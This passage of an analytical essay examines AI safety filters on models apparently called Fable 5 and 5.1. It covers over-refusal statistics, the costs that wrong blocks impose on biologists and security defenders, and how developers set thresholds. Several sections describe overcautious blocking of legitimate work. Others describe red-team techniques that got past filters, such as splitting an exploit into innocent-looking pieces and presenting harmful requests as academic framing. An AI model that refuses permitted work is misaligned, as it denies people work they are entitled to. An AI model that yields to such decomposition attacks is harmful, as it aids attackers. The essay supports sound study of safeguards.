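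In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the new design had a refusal rate of 0.05% and the older one 0.073%, a cut of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute. The paper also compares its 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. Much of that apparent fall probably comes from differences in the traffic, the rules and the unit of counting, since one paper counted conversations and the other queries.

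The new design also relies partly on a linear probe, a detector that uses the guarded model's internal calculations and needs little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all were set to refuse the same share of everyday conversations. A developer can therefore change its filter and block more scientists without any change in the overall refusal rate it reports.

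Anthropic's recent system cards often give comparisons instead of rates. The card for Fable 5.1 states that its cyber filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but is more likely to trigger than Opus 5's because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Anthropic's August announcement reports an 85% cut in biology fallbacks but not the starting rate. The cut could be from 10% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%, which would affect very different numbers of people.

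Anthropic came closer to measuring the cost to defenders in the Opus 5 card. The company sampled real cybersecurity sessions from two older Opus models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often different models' filters blocked them. Opus 5's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. The method would work for biology too. However, the sample excludes defenders who had already stopped using Claude, and the result depends on which sessions the language model classed as defensive.

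### Fallbacks and complaints

Outsiders can count how often a model falls back to another on a benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. seconds0 had seen no blocks on computer security, which again shows how much the results depend on the questions chosen.

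Complaints can expose errors that no test designer would think of. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a Claude Code user's report that Fable 5 had refused a session in which the only input was "hello!", which would not appear in a test of dangerous-looking prompts. But the number of bug reports depends on how many users know where to file them, and one user may file several. A hidden safeguard, like the one for AI research in June, would produce hardly any complaints.

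### A thousand wrong blocks for each right one

A classifier that seems accurate can still block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95 of the 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 100,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,050 for each malicious one it stops.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks for each correct one | Share of all blocks that are wrong |
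|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,050 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 105 | 99.1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 53 | 98.1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 | 51% |

The last column is the false discovery rate, which *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) defines as the share of positive classifications that are wrong. It depends on how rare the classifier's target is. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same effect in internet censorship, where much or almost all of what the censor blocks is innocent if the false positive rate equals or exceeds the share of banned traffic. In this example only 0.001% of requests are malicious, so the filter's false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.001% if even half of its blocks are to be correct.

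The 35% error figure for ChatGPT agent's second classifier is also a false discovery rate. On ordinary traffic, where dangerous content is rarer than in OpenAI's test set, the rate would be much higher.

A filter that wrongly blocks 1,050 requests for each malicious one it stops may still be worth using. If each wrong block wastes one minute of a user's time, stopping a malicious request takes up about 17 hours of other people's time, which most people would accept if the request were a real step towards a biological weapon. Counting requests may also understate the filter's benefit. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need reliable answers to the vast majority of many separate questions, so an attacker who gets 5 answers out of 100 may gain very little.

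A filter can have the same low rate even if it blocks everything some users send. Suppose 1 million people send those 10 million requests, ten each, and 1,000 of them are biologists. If the filter blocks every request from the biologists and none from anyone else, it blocks 10,000 harmless requests, and the developer can truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The rate of wrong blocks also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked and the blocks are independent, a programmer who sends 50 requests in a session has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block. A developer could report either number for the same filter, and the rate per request sounds far better. The Executive Brief quotes an Anthropic figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5.

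### From blocks to costs

The total cost to legitimate users is roughly

*C* = *N* × *f* × *v* + *D*

where *N* is the number of harmless requests, *f* the false positive rate, *v* the average value a user loses when a weaker model answers or none does, and *D* the cost of delay, such as the time people spend rewording requests or restarting jobs.

With 10 million harmless requests and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks 10,000. If each block costs the user $2 in lost value and five minutes of time worth $60 an hour, the total is $20,000 + $50,000 = $70,000, or about $740 for each of the 95 malicious requests caught. That cost is low if those requests could have led to an attack, but blocking them prevents nothing if the senders can get the same answers from an open-weight model.

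The average *v* has to be taken over the blocked requests, not all requests. Suppose 9.9 million requests are everyday questions, each worth 10 cents more with the stronger model, and the filter blocks 0.01% of them. Another 100,000 requests come from professional biologists and are worth $20 more each, and the filter blocks 9% of those. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but the true loss is about $180,000, and nearly all of it falls on the biologists. Multiplying the 10 million requests by the overall rate and by the average value of all requests, about 30 cents, would give only $3,000.

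Developers know *N* from their own logs. Only *f* has a series of published figures, and those have the problems described above. This *f* is also larger than the one Anthropic would report, because it includes honest questions that fall within a filter's intended scope.

Researchers have measured only part of *v*, using test scores. Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference between them shows how much the fallback answers add to the score. To find how much the filter lowers the score, a tester would also need the score of the unfiltered model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public.

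Prices give a rough minimum for these costs. Customers paid $25 more per million tokens for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, which comes to five cents on a 2,000-token answer. A drug chemist may lose thousands of times that amount.

The evidence for *D* is mainly anecdotal. Hugging Face's account of its blocked logs, for example, gives no figure for the time lost. *Censorship Resistance* deals with a similar gap by using the accuracy of the censor's tools as a proxy for the total cost, because the political and financial cost of failure is too hard to establish. Studies of AI refusals do much the same when they report percentages as the cost.

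### People who never appear in the logs

All four measures depend on a request or a complaint, so they leave out a scientist who reads that Fable 5 blocks virology and never starts a project. They can even improve as people give up. If half the biologists in the example above leave, the filter wrongly blocks half as many of their requests, and the overall false positive rate falls by almost half. A developer who saw only that rate might think the filter had improved.

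When blocked requests slow a security team down, some of the harm falls on other people, such as customers whose data an intruder steals while the team looks for a model that will read the log. Investigators could list what the intruder did between the first blocked request and the first useful answer. They would still have to guess how much of it a faster team would have prevented, much as economists in the 1990s had to guess what foreign buyers would have done if American firms could have sold them stronger encryption.

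A developer could measure how many users a wrong block drives away, using records it already has. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold, say 0.80. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but only the first gets an answer. Comparing people just either side of a cut-off is a standard method in economics, called regression discontinuity.

The study would go as follows:

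1. Take each user's first request that scores between 0.78 and 0.82, so that people who reword a blocked request until it passes don't distort the comparison.
2. Have reviewers who can't see the scores remove the requests that look malicious.
3. Compare the share of users on each side who have stopped using the service 60 days later.
4. Ask a sample of those who left which model they use now, if any.

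Suppose 12% of users just below the threshold leave, compared with 15% of those just above it. A wrong block would then drive away about three users in every hundred. With about 2,000 users on each side, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The result would apply only to borderline requests. A virologist whose questions all score 0.99 has no near-identical colleague below the threshold to compare her with, and she may be the most likely to leave. Only the developer has the scores, so outsiders would need its help to run the study.

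## Do developers count these costs when they set thresholds?

A developer could consider the people it blocks when it writes a threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, chooses safeguards, or revises those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which imposed most of the restrictions described so far, leave users' losses out of their thresholds and mention them mostly when choosing or loosening safeguards.

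Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the introduction to version 3.4, in force from July, Anthropic writes that it wants to ensure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Almost all the costs it then describes are dangers to the world, not losses to blocked users. The table compares the policy, and Anthropic's statements about applying it, with OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's later statements.

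| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Users absent; capability and harm only | Users absent; five criteria, all about the danger |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed it | Users absent; evidence of capability | Users absent from the stated reasons; "cannot rule out" is enough |
| Choosing safeguards | Exemptions for trusted users; the August post on Fable 5 weighs frustration against catastrophe | A general aim to unlock benefits; an admission that filters will stop some safe uses |
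| Revising them | Policy tracks the effect on risk; the August post aims for fewer false positives | The rewrite announced in August 2026 followed security problems |

### Writing the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The definition does not include how useful the model's skill in biology is to legitimate scientists, for example in developing a malaria vaccine.

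OpenAI's approach is similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The novelty criterion gives users some indirect protection, because OpenAI should not restrict a capability that adds no new danger.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5. The threshold in the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A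 model that only speeds up an expert team might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. However, the new wording includes weapons whose damage would only match that of COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of past versions that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", and does not mention users. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new definition is reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon.

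The narrower threshold did little for biologists. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it, yet Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, still sends professional biology requests to an Opus model. Anthropic can justify this because it already treats several Claude models as having crossed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. Those models' filters vary widely in breadth, so the threshold alone doesn't determine how much access a biologist loses.

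Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a cost, but it is the cost of replacing the company's own staff. A model can cross the threshold by doing all the work of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed it

Whether a model can help to build a weapon doesn't depend on how useful it is to chemists. Developers can reasonably leave users out of that judgment when the evidence is clear, but it often isn't. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days.

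A developer that restricts a model because there is a slight possibility that it is dangerous is assuming that users lose very little compared with what an attack would destroy. That may be true, but a "cannot rule out" rule doesn't require the developer to state or defend that assumption.

Some precautions don't restrict users. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The precaution took staff time, but no customer lost access.

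Anthropic has also acknowledged that its tests can be too strict. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". In the same revision it decided that an early threshold for models that can act on their own should prompt further tests instead of stronger safeguards. Both changes made it less likely that a model would be wrongly classed as dangerous. Anthropic presented them as corrections to its estimate of the danger and did not argue that the old rules had harmed anyone.

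### Choosing the safeguards

The clearest statement of the trade-off is Anthropic's August 2026 post on Fable 5's biology filter. The post discusses the choice of safeguards but not the threshold. Anthropic had already decided that the model was dangerous and was choosing how to release it.

Blocking almost all biology was better than making everyone wait weeks or months for a precise filter, because biologists would have had to use an older model either way. Choosing between the broad filter and a looser one was harder, because the looser one would have spared biologists but might have let through help with an attack. Anthropic chose the broad filter because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", but gave no estimate of how likely misuse was, how much more of it the broad filter would prevent, or how much work biologists would lose.

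Anthropic also described the loss mildly, calling the filter "frustrating for legitimate biology users", but it writes in the same post that biology and medicine are AI's greatest opportunity to do good. If that is right, the harm of blocking biologists includes delayed research as well as annoyance. Offering life scientists vetted access on the day of release would have reduced that harm without loosening the public filter, although a sound vetting scheme takes time to build.

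The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a minimum standard for safeguards but doesn't limit their side effects. Anthropic commits to keeping its filters against known weapons at least as robust as its original ones, and to maintaining "equally or more robust measures over time". The policy doesn't require the filters to stay broad, since a more accurate classifier could resist attackers better while blocking fewer scientists. But a developer that can't make its classifier more accurate can still meet the standard by blocking more requests.

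Anthropic most clearly considers benefits when it decides whom to exempt. In 2024 it planned to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and on "the beneficial nature of their use-case". An approved vaccine researcher's work can therefore count in her favour, but equally valuable work by someone who can't apply isn't considered.

OpenAI says in its framework that it wants "to unlock the benefits of these technologies while addressing their risks". Its test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened this standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is vague about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach. The critic fears weak safeguards, but a vague standard also makes it hard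 for a blocked user to show that a filter is stricter than the framework requires.

### Benefits without the cost of the filter

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and has committed to explaining in each one whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. That is a different question from whether a particular safeguard is worth what users lose because of it.

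Suppose a model is worth 120 units to its users without a filter and carries a risk worth 11. A broad filter reduces the value to 100 and the risk to 10. The release passes Anthropic's test easily, because 100 is much more than 10. But the filter removes 20 units of value to eliminate one unit of risk.

The benefits Anthropic lists are also mostly about the company. In the contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report, the benefits section covers those of Anthropic's "operating as a frontier AI company", such as making safer practices workable and informing the world. The overall risk assessment and the decision on whether benefits justify risks together take up less than one page. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits in the August report included Project Glasswing, support for some safety laws, and openness about the company's models. Anthropic concluded that its continued development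 of AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this", though he could see both sides.

### Revising the decisions

Risk Reports must also describe notable changes to safeguards and how they affect overall risk. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it doesn't promise to check whether existing filters still need to be as broad as they are. It loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August anyway, which shows that a developer may reduce false positives without being required to. Users can't count on this happening again, or by any particular date.

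OpenAI's revisions in August 2026 moved towards stricter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment during training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. OpenAI bears the losses from such a pause itself, so it has much more reason to notice them than to notice what a virologist loses to a filter.

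### Beyond Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) describes the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted as broadly similar to its own, but a similar structure doesn't show how Google DeepMind treats the costs to its users. Meta wrote in its first framework, in 2025, that it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release models. Like Anthropic's risk-benefit test, that promise applies to models and doesn't require the company to ask whether a given restriction is worth its cost.

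Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models have to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for specific regulatory obligations, has a section on this decision and sets tiers of risk for areas such as cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A company could make almost any risk acceptable by blocking enough requests, so this kind of test limits the danger but not how much the company blocks.

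Omissions from companies' voluntary frameworks can also carry over into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### The case for leaving costs out

Developers have reason to prefer a wrong block to a missed attack, and to set the threshold by the danger alone. A pandemic can kill millions of people and can't be undone, while a developer can loosen a filter the following month. A threshold that depends only on capability is also simpler, because outsiders can ask whether the model has the capability without agreeing on the value of cancer research.

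Developers may also lose revenue when blocked users cancel their subscriptions, so part of "the cost to users" falls on the developer. If that cost counted in the threshold, a company about to launch a product could use it to justify deciding that the model wasn't dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* gives an example of this pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model without adequate safeguards already in place, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

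Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to rewrite or get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He wants companies to keep to their thresholds even then and accept some real costs, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply.

The strongest argument that all developers count these costs is that none sets its threshold at "can explain what a virus is". That threshold would make a model much safer, but useless to too many people. Developers have therefore already judged how much usefulness to give up, and leaving costs out of the written thresholds only hides that judgment from the people it affects.

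Commercial pressure also doesn't protect all users equally. A company loses more revenue when programmers leave than when a few thousand virologists do. Anthropic's broad filter at Fable 5's launch fits this pattern, since it shut out a small group of users while keeping the model open to the largest groups of customers. The danger was greater in biology, so the filter doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons. But a rule that ignores costs leaves small groups of users without formal or commercial protection.

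### The case for counting them

Restrictions can cause harm too. A drug may reach patients later, or an intruder may stay in a hospital's network for longer because the model won't read a log. The people harmed are as real as the victims of an attack, though they are harder to identify. If a developer counts only the danger, every extra block looks like an improvement, however small the gain, and the developer has no reason to stop adding them.

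The main difficulty is that the harm prevented is uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report put the chance that a given threat actor would try to develop a novel biological weapon at 1% to 10%, that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and that the actor would then use the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cited other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three ranges for ten threat actors gives the same two figures. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low.

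Anthropic also estimated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. That implies tens of trillions of dollars in damage from the event itself, and Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much. The table assumes that an attack would do $200 trillion in damage, and it uses an invented figure of 1% for the share of the risk that a filter prevents.

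| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected damage per year | $1 billion | $400 billion |
| Damage that the filter prevents per year | $10 million | $4 billion |

If the filter costs biologists $500 million a year (also an invented figure), it saves eight times what it costs on the high estimate and a fiftieth of what it costs on the low one. A developer could reach either result with numbers it can defend, and it would be assessing its own product. The result could also be biased towards release, because lost work is easier to document than an attack that never happened, as the debate over encryption controls showed in the 1990s.

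This is a strong objection to putting a cost-benefit calculation inside the threshold, but a weaker one to counting costs when choosing safeguards. A developer comparing two filters for the same model doesn't need to know the absolute risk if one catches as many attacks as the other and blocks fewer scientists. The table also undermines the claim that catastrophic harm always outweighs the cost to users, because on the low estimate it doesn't.

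If developers count these costs when they revise their rules, they can act sooner on poor evidence, because they can loosen a mistaken restriction once they have good evidence. Mowshowitz accepts this advantage even though he wants firm commitments. He argues that a company that could never make its rules more lenient could never risk making them strict. But he would set a higher bar for loosening rules than companies do now, especially when a release is pending.

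### Who speaks for the people who are blocked?

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives nobody the job of representing customers when Anthropic assesses risk. The company's specialists draft each Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outside experts to do so too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, of their decision.

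Outside reviewers can't easily fill the gap. Under its policy, Anthropic requires them to know how to test for dangerous capabilities and to have no financial interest in the company. It asks them to judge the report's information and reasoning, state their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk further. A reviewer could argue that Anthropic has exaggerated a danger, but the company doesn't ask reviewers to assess whether a safeguard blocks too much.

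At least one published review has pushed towards caution. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report about AI that automates research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR was doing what Anthropic had asked, but if reviewers look mainly for underestimated risks, developers will hear about those more often than about overestimated ones.

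Anthropic's policy recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden", but it makes no equivalent recommendation for scientists or security staff. It also doesn't require Anthropic to consult them or to publish how often its filters block harmless requests. Risk Reports must discuss how effective the safeguards are. Anthropic could include false positive rates there, but describing how well the filters stop misuse would meet the requirement.

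OpenAI's governance framework has a section on input from external experts. These could include biologists who know what work the filters block, but an expert on biological weapons is likely to give different advice from a biologist whose experiment was blocked. Anthropic (2026) welcomes feedback on its voluntary commitments from "the AI community and policymakers", which leaves out most of the people its biology filter affects.

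For the August revision, Anthropic consulted what it called a diverse range of experts inside and outside the company. It didn't name them or say whether any were scientists whose work the filter had blocked. It also invited feedback from users, but people who have already left are unlikely to send any.

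## Can false alarms be reduced without letting more misuse through?

In August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology questions that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. In September it cut interruptions from its cyber filter by about 60%. Whether these changes let more misuse through depends on how Anthropic made them.

### One boundary, two errors

A safeguard classifier scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks everything above a boundary. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous requests, with these invented results:

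| Classifier and boundary | Harmless questions blocked, out of 1,000 | Dangerous requests missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, strict boundary | 400 | 2 |
| Old classifier, middle boundary | 60 | 15 |
| Old classifier, lenient boundary | 10 | 40 |
| Retrained classifier, strict boundary | 60 | 2 |

Moving the old classifier's boundary from strict to middle means it blocks 340 fewer harmless questions but lets 13 more dangerous requests through. No boundary makes both errors rare, because some harmless and some dangerous requests get the same score. Retraining helps by making the scores of harmless and dangerous requests more distinct.

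In this example, moving the boundary and retraining each cut false positives by 85%, so a developer that published only that figure would look equally successful whichever method it used.

Retraining can't separate a vaccine developer from a weapon-maker who sends the same words, so some users will still need vetted access.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

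The margin catches dangerous requests that score a little lower than they should. It also protects against minor jailbreaks, because a trick that slightly lowers a request's score may get the user only a harmless answer. A developer that narrows the margin loses some of this protection, even if the classifier still catches every plainly worded dangerous request. Tests for missed misuse have to include people trying to get around the filter.

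Anthropic faced this trade-off when it responded to the US order in June. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and acknowledged that this would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, programmers were interrupted more often to stop Fable 5 from giving help that much weaker models already gave.

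In July Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block ransomware, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing, which professionals also do legitimately. Some low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, falls largely within the safety margin. Log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart count as benign, so Anthropic regards any block on them as a likely false positive. By that standard, Fable was wrong to refuse parts of Hugging Face's investigation. Analysts who are blocked can cite the list, though publishing it doesn't prevent such errors.

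### The August biology revision

Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution, the written rules it learns from, to describe harmless uses in detail. After retraining the classifier, they checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

Anthropic says it moved the boundary to let more of the safety margin through and also made the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. This combines the second and fourth rows of the invented example. The company did not say how much of the 85% came from each change.

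The announcement's text also gives no rate of missed misuse before or after the revision, and no results from attempts to trick the new classifier. Without those rates, "generally" could mean 99% of dangerous requests or 90%.

The 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests, because such requests are so rare. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 requests a day to the weaker model, ten of them dangerous, and the new one sends 150. If those 150 include all ten dangerous requests, fallbacks have fallen by 85%. If the new classifier catches only five of the ten and sends the same 140 harmless ones, the total is 145 and the fall is 85.5%, which is almost the same.

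Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September Anthropic wrote that the classifier fires 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which could leave a virologist no better off. If the August description is right and people kept asking the same mix of questions, professional research requests made up at most about 15% of the fallbacks in June, because those requests still go to an Opus model. Most of the blocks would then have hit students, patients and other ordinary users, perhaps partly because many biologists had stopped trying.

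Anthropic could answer most of this question by running a fixed set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, through both versions of the classifier. It could publish the share that each version missed and keep the requests secret.

A low miss rate only helps if the classifier is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August Risk Report that the filters had not covered those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Tests of the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this gap.

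### The September cyber revision

Anthropic wrote that its newest cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, and also that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These figures measure different things, because interventions include correct blocks.

Part of the fall comes from the rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose the old filter interrupted users 100 times, 35 of them for this kind of work. Permitting the work would remove those 35 interruptions without making the classifier more accurate, and better accuracy would have to remove only 25 more to reach a 60% fall. Anthropic hasn't published the actual split between the two.

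The rule change may still be a good one. Anthropic continues to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, reasoning that people with the source code are mostly defenders, while people with only the compiled program are more often attackers. This is a sensible way to guess who is asking, but it works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

Anthropic published much more evidence about missed misuse here than it did for biology. According to the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, the classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in the company's own test. A test that a classifier passes completely can't show a small decline, so the attempts to break the filter are more informative:

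- Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get help with tasks such as ransomware and data theft. It could make 400 calls to the model, learned when it had been blocked, and could go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. It never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone.
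- Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to the model. It extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with the pieces. In four of them, the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do as much on their own, though it doesn't report having tested this.

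A large increase in missed cyber misuse is unlikely, although most of the evidence for this comes from work that Anthropic ran or commissioned. The remaining safeguards still lower the model's score by roughly five points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, scored 60.9%.

### Publishing both errors

Anthropic also tests the model without its classifiers, and for these tests it reports both types of error. The table shows the share of harmful prompts on which the model gave harmful help and the share of harmless prompts it refused.

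| Model and setting | Harmful help given | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, programming interface | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, programming interface | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless prompts but gave harmful help more often than Fable 5. Anthropic attributes much of that increase to questions about illegal drugs and says that its grading is strict. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless prompts than Fable 5 and gave harmful help about as often, which is a net improvement.

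Readers can tell these two results apart only because both columns are there, so a refusal rate published alone would not be enough.

### Partial answers and second thoughts

A model can give a partial answer where it would once have refused. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In training, OpenAI penalises harmful detail in the answer and otherwise rewards usefulness, rather than mainly teaching the model to decide whether a question is acceptable. Someone who asks how to grow a virus might get the principles without a working protocol.

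OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness, but from its own tests. Partial answers probably help a student more than a virologist doing lab work. They also don't stop the method Trajectory Labs used, which combined individually acceptable pieces into something harmful.

Letting the model reason about a request before refusing it should help when a filter reacts mainly to vocabulary. In the biology tests, this worked fairly well for Grok 4.6 but less well for GPT-5.5.

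A model that considers a user's reasons for a request may accept bad ones, whereas a keyword filter is cruder but ignores reasons altogether. Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as presenting it as an academic exercise. In long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

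### Appeals and expiry dates

Appeals can correct wrong blocks. Anthropic has a form for approved cyber users to report them, but the instructions include no figures on how often staff agree or how quickly they act. Attackers could also use appeals to learn where the line falls between allowed and blocked requests.

Developers could still treat wrong blocks more seriously than they do. Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, based on how much a technique helps an attacker, how widely it works, and how easily people can find and use it. Staff may raise the score but never lower it. A similar scale could rate wrong blocks by how many people are affected, how urgent their work is, and whether they have a substitute.

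Complaints to the press and lost customers already put some pressure on developers to reduce false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Designations could also expire unless the developer renewed them with fresh evidence, which would put the burden on whoever wants to keep the restriction. The encryption controls worked the opposite way, because firms had to keep renewing their permission to export 56-bit products, while the restriction had no end date.

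Anthropic's jailbreak scale already adjusts for what existing tools can do. The company gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology has no such adjustment because its baseline is fixed at 2021.

A serious drawback of expiry is that a designation could lapse because staff were busy or a product launch was near. Each developer could also cite its competitors' lax filters as proof that its own model added no risk. It would be safer to keep the restriction after the deadline but require the developer to retest and publish its reasons. I know of no trial of either approach.

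### Protection outside the model

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks burden people who order DNA but not those who only ask questions about viruses.

In autumn 2026 the US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a summary of a *Science* report in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

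DNA screening alone has known gaps. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of sequences won't be enough once people can design new organisms fairly easily. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says AI-designed sequences can already evade traditional screening, and recommends checks at remote-controlled laboratories and on desktop machines that make DNA.

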